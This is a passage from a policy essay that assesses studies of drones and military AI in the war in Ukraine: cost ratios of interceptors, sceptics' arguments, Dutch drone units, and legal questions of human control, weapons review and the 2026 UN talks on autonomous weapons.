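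The February report gave Merops a cost-to-kill ratio of more than 13 to 1, meaning each dollar spent on interceptors destroyed $13 worth of Russian drones. It cites a news headline about $200 million worth of Russian drones and $15 million worth of interceptors, which gives the same ratio. The ratio implies a price of about $200,000 for a Shahed, but the June paper puts the production cost of the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, at only $30,000 to $80,000.

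| Assumed cost of one Russian drone | Return if one interceptor destroys it | Return if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000, implied in February | 13 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| $80,000, upper estimate in June | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| $30,000, lower estimate in June | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A return of 2 to 1 or 5 to 1 is much more believable, and still good. It excludes the cost of radars, crews and interceptors that miss, but also the value of the power station or barracks that the defenders save. Speed may become a bigger problem than price, because Russia's jet-powered Geran-3 reportedly flies at 300 to 600 km/h, while Ukraine's upgraded Sting interceptor reaches 315 km/h. This supports the June paper's recommendation to combine interceptor drones with guns and missiles.

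### What the sceptics say

Sweijs and colleagues acknowledge that a growing group of authors urges caution, and cite three texts. Tracy makes the most developed argument in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, finding that new weapons usually prove neither revolutionary nor useless once armies have used them. They become a normal part of existing ways of fighting, as poison gas did in the First World War. Tracy studies four Russian weapons: two hypersonic missiles, a ballistic missile and a glide bomb. According to TNSR's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a podcast episode about the article, Patriot systems intercepted the hypersonic missiles, while the glide bombs proved effective.

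None of these weapons is a small drone, so Tracy's evidence applies to HCSS only by analogy. It is also less of a problem for FPV drones, which both armies have used in huge numbers for years, than for AI-guided munitions, whose performance is still largely unproven. The warning therefore applies more to Stevens than to the June paper.

Greenwood, a retired colonel, accepts in *What Military Revolution?* that drones have given both sides "significant tactical advantages", but objects to the "euphoria" that treats them as the war-winning technology of the future. Oliviero and Halton likewise praise the "amazing advances" of Ukrainian units while warning against "learning the wrong lessons" from them. Much of this is compatible with HCSS's view. Sweijs and colleagues call the war "not a template for every future war", and expect a NATO war to involve more contested airspace, better-coordinated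 brigades, nuclear restraint and a Russian army that has changed since 2022. They write that drones supplement close combat, that infantry must still take and hold ground, and that the usefulness of equipment still depends on good leadership of combined forces.

Other sceptics raise points that this reply doesn't fully answer. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10–15% of vehicles and mostly strike those that mines or missiles have already stopped. The two-thirds figure that Stevens uses is much higher, but it includes damaged equipment, and both a mine and a drone may be credited with the same tank. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, questions whether aerial drones will remain dominant as defences improve. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, which discusses the American analyst Michael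 O'Hanlon's work, argues that drones can dominate a static front but only add to other weapons in a war of movement.

The argument about movement is the most serious for HCSS, which largely leaves it out of its transfer test. The best reply comes from Carnegie Endowment (2026), which argues that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs and points to the trouble Iranian drones have caused American and Gulf forces. That trouble is evidence that cheap drones matter against advanced armies, though attacks on bases and cities differ from a land battle. Buying drones and defences against them makes sense on either view. Giving up tanks or artillery to pay for them would need much better evidence, and HCSS doesn't recommend it.

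### What Europe should finish, and what the Dutch have begun

Sweijs and colleagues sort their recommendations by urgency. Within three to five years (by about 2029 to 2031), European armies should finish equipping their units with drones and counter-drone weapons at scale, and make deception and control of radio emissions routine. In that time, they need only start work on the European replacement for Maven, which should be ready early in the next decade. This order is sensible because armies can buy drones and change their training much faster than several governments can agree on shared software. It would also leave Europe dependent on Maven throughout the years when HCSS considers the threat most pressing.

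The Dutch armed forces had already begun setting up drone units when the June paper appeared. On 22 March 2026 their commander, Onno Eichelsheim, announced that they would recruit 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units within all combat formations. The Dutch broadcaster WNL reported that the first units would start on 1 April and quoted him as saying that the Netherlands was the first NATO country to introduce them. Sweijs and colleagues contrast the Dutch figure with the 101,000 personnel in Russia's Unmanned Systems Force. Russia has about eight times the population of the Netherlands and is at war, so the comparison exaggerates the Dutch shortfall, but the gap would still be large after allowing for both.

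The plan resembles what HCSS recommends, but HCSS may not have prompted it. Sweijs and colleagues present it as an example of change already under way, and the defence ministry had announced an action plan for producing uncrewed systems before Stevens published his brief. The new units are also smaller than the 1,800-strong force he outlined for FPV drones. It is unclear from the recruitment figure whether the units will fly manual drones, AI-guided munitions or a mix of the two.

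## What does this imply for the governance of military AI?

An operator may be unable to call back a weapon that works without a radio link. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and obliges attackers to take constant care to spare them. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't do.

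Stevens's brief and the June 2026 paper both recommend more military AI, but neither contains a legal analysis. HCSS did study robotic and autonomous systems, including their ethics, for the Royal Netherlands Army between 2019 and 2021. It now runs the secretariat of GC REAIM, which has published detailed guidance on military AI.

### Who can still stop the attack?

People mean different things by "human control", so it helps to ask the same three questions about each kind of system.

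| System | Who selects the target? | Who approves the attack? | When can a person last step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone locked on to a chosen target | A person | The same person | Until the link fails, perhaps seconds before impact |
| Munition that finds a target and waits | Software | A person | At approval, or later if the link holds |
| Weapon that finds and strikes by itself | Software | Nobody approves the individual target | At launch, if the weapon has no radio |
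| Target-suggesting software | A person, from the software's suggestions | A person | Before firing, and afterwards only if the weapon allows it |

Last-mile targeting raises the fewest new problems. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h, the speed Stevens gives for the Lancet, arrives about 11 seconds later. The operator can't recall it in that time, but nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and a shell often flies for longer. Unlike a shell, though, the drone steers itself, and simple guidance software follows a shape without identifying it, so the drone could switch from a tank to a passing car.

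Stevens wants the Dutch army to buy something close to a munition that finds a target and waits for approval. A person controls each attack while the link works, and the crucial design choice is what the munition does when the link fails. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it goes ahead, it has become an autonomous weapon. The same munition could do either, depending on its software, so a promise that a person makes the key decisions is not enough. The buyer should specify what happens when the link fails and test it under jamming.

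When a weapon finds and strikes targets without approval, people control only the launch and the limits they set beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will hit, or when and where. Russia's V2U is probably such a weapon, but so are some much older ones. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists the guns that more than 40 states have mounted on ships since the 1980s to destroy incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radars. An incoming missile is easy to recognise and always military, whereas a vehicle near the front may carry soldiers or civilians.

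With target-suggesting software such as DELTA, a person decides on every target but may not really check it. GC REAIM warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In August 2025 DELTA was identifying 2,000 targets a day, or about 15 for each Ukrainian brigade. Even at that rate, people may have little time to check, because targets can come in bursts and a moving vehicle may soon be out of reach. How long people spent checking targets and how often they rejected them would be better evidence of human control than the daily total.

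### Can AI tell a soldier from a civilian?

Stevens writes that AI is "much better at distinguishing between combatants and non-combatants", and offers this as a reason why small drones are now the superior way to discriminate between targets. If true, this would change the discussion here, but he cites no source for it. The paragraph's only footnote supports the next sentence, which is about denying an enemy the air below 3 km. He also doesn't say what AI is better than, which could be a drone pilot, an artillery crew or an older guided weapon.

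A drone can watch a target up close before striking, while a gun crew often fires at coordinates. That advantage comes from the camera, so a drone flown by a human pilot has it too. GC REAIM sees some potential for AI to help commanders estimate harm to civilians and locate civilians who need aid. Neither point shows that software identifies combatants better than people do.

On that point the Commission finds "little empirical evidence" that using AI to identify targets in armed conflict reduces civilian harm. It also reports repeated failures in practice, including the misclassification of civilians, but on thin evidence. It cites a 2021 chapter by one of its own commissioners and a review by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The evidence from Ukraine is no more encouraging for Stevens. The software described in earlier sections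 mostly spots equipment or follows shapes. In the reported V2U incident of May 2025, the drones attacked after detecting vehicles and civilians.

Recognising a tank is much easier than recognising a combatant. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but he may look almost the same on camera as he did a minute earlier. Civilians may wear military-style clothing or carry hunting rifles.

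Accuracy also depends on who is present. Suppose software correctly flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 2% of civilians (invented rates that are probably generous).

- Among 980 soldiers and 20 civilians near a trench line, it flags 931 soldiers and, on average, fewer than one civilian.
- Among 50 soldiers and 950 civilians in a town, it flags about 48 soldiers and 19 civilians, so more than a quarter of the people it flags are civilians.

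The same software could therefore give an army excellent results in the kill zone and terrible ones in a Baltic city. Stevens's claim might hold for some narrow task, but showing this would take a test in which people and software judge the same footage, including civilians and surrendering soldiers. Until someone publishes such a test, the Dutch army shouldn't treat the claim as a reason to buy.

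### What does the Commission ask for?

The Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM in 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague. Byung-se Yun chairs it, and the 17 other commissioners come from fields such as law, computer science and military strategy. Their central idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and considering them until the armed forces retire it.

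GC REAIM wants ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions to remain with human operators. The main duties it describes fall on different groups:

- States should adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, review the legality of new weapons, test them rigorously and give companies incentives to design responsibly.
- Armed forces should train commanders and operators to understand how a system can fail, monitor its performance in use and feed what they learn into later reviews.
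- Developers should investigate legal and ethical problems before they build a system, check the quality of its data, and help to maintain it once it is in service.

For the munition that waits for approval, these duties would require designers to specify how it responds to a lost link and operators to understand that response before launch. The guidance is less helpful on how much control is enough. An operator can be legally responsible for launching a V2U without having any influence over which vehicle it hits.

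Only one of the Commission's five core recommendations, keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, calls for agreement "at a legally binding level". But the Commission says states could pursue this through national policy declarations, which are usually much weaker than a treaty.

The Commission's table of current military uses of AI includes three examples from the war in Ukraine: drones that locate enemy positions without satellite navigation, an automated turret called Sky Sentinel that shoots down Russian attack drones, and the V2U. The first example comes from the March 2025 CSIS study that HCSS also uses, so it does not independently confirm what HCSS reports.

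GC REAIM states that the chair and commissioners, not the expert advisers, are responsible for the Commission's views. Two commissioners, Stuart Russell and Mary Ellen O'Connell, have gone further in their own publications and argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Commission's core recommendations do not include. Russell cited the war in Ukraine as a reason. Ingvild Bode, one of the expert advisers, has written separately about how loitering munitions challenge human control, and about how the everyday practices of armed forces create norms before diplomats agree on any. The Commission adopts her point about norms, so the way the Dutch army uses its first AI-guided munitions could influence what other armies consider acceptable.

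HCSS offers a third perspective, though the people overlap. Tim Sweijs, who worked on all three war studies, is also the Commission's scientific adviser. Because that expertise was available, the lack of legal analysis in the brief and the June paper is more surprising. The overlap does not make the Commission responsible for HCSS's advice on weapons, or HCSS authors for the Commission's views on law.

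### Can legal review keep pace with the software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement suits a howitzer, which changes little over decades, better than a drone whose software may change several times a year.

A full six-month legal review would leave the reviewed version two or three innovations out of date at the pace Stevens describes. Six months is only an assumption, and many innovations concern radios or batteries rather than targeting, but even a much faster review would not keep up.

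GC REAIM partly anticipates this. It treats testing and review as recurring tasks and argues that a state's duty to take reasonable precautions changes as risks change. It also notes that machine-learning systems may perform poorly on data unlike their training data. Software trained on Ukrainian footage might therefore need new tests before an army uses it in Finland, even if the code hasn't changed.

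Neither the Commission nor HCSS proposes the following approach, which is an inference from these points. An army could review a weapon together with limits on what it may attack, where and for how long, and on what it does without a link. After a quick standard test, engineers could then release updates that stay within those limits. Any update that changed how the weapon selects targets, or let it attack without approval, would need a new legal review. Lawyers would have to help write the standard tests in peacetime, because a front-line unit won't have the time.

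Such a system would restrict the freedom to experiment that HCSS wants for lower-level units. That freedom is sensible for antennas, decoys and supply drones. Units should have less room to experiment with target-recognition software, because a unit that retrains it over a weekend could create what is legally a new weapon without anyone outside the unit noticing.

### A treaty, or the law that exists?

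The REAIM summits have produced only voluntary commitments. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the call to action from The Hague in 2023, and 63 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not.

Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In a working paper for those talks, ICRC (2026), the Red Cross asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and would restrict the others to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and artillery, which are military whatever their current use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert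 group's draft text in August, up from the 42 that Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported a year earlier.

Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave each state to judge its own weapons, often in secret, and they want to act before these weapons become too common to regulate. Opponents can reply that humanitarian law already covers every weapon. GC REAIM agrees that the law applies whatever the technology, but adds that AI may require states to clarify or elaborate existing rules. That seems right, because the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is clear enough but does not settle how long a weapon may search for targets after its operator loses contact.

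Another objection is that limits would handicap the defender. An army that must keep a link to every weapon will lose more of them to jamming, and an enemy that breaks the rules will gain an advantage. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one. This objection is serious against a rule that requires constant contact, but much weaker against the ICRC's ban on targeting people, which would still allow last-mile targeting of tanks and automated defence against drones. The ICRC's other limit, which would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, would restrict an army more. Civilian trucks and pickups often carry military supplies, which makes them military objectives by use rather than by nature. An autonomous weapon could not attack them, even where Ukraine or a NATO army would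 have good military reasons to do so.

A treaty's definitions will also determine how much of the AI in Ukraine it covers. A draft that ThePrint described in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. This wording would cover the V2U if Bondar is right about it. It would probably not cover last-mile targeting, because a person selects the target, nor would it cover DELTA.

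### What did the UN talks decide in 2026?

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told delegates, according to a UN transcript (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the agreed text defines these weapons and was meant as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the Geneva talks require consensus, so the size of the majority matters little there.

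The convention's review conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states begin negotiating rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2:00 on 21 November, the draft still directed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. His detailed account is valuable, but his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

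ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed less favourably. In The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair, Julien Thöni, describes it as a decision to start drafting an instrument over the next two years. Both descriptions are fair, because the states agreed to write something but left open whether it will bind anyone. Russia, the United States or any other member can still block the result.

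HCSS wants European armies to equip their units with drones and counter-drone weapons by about 2029 to 2031, so they would have to sign many of the contracts before the drafting ends in 2028. The Dutch army will therefore have to rely first on its own legal reviews and purchasing terms to limit what a munition may do after it loses its communications link.
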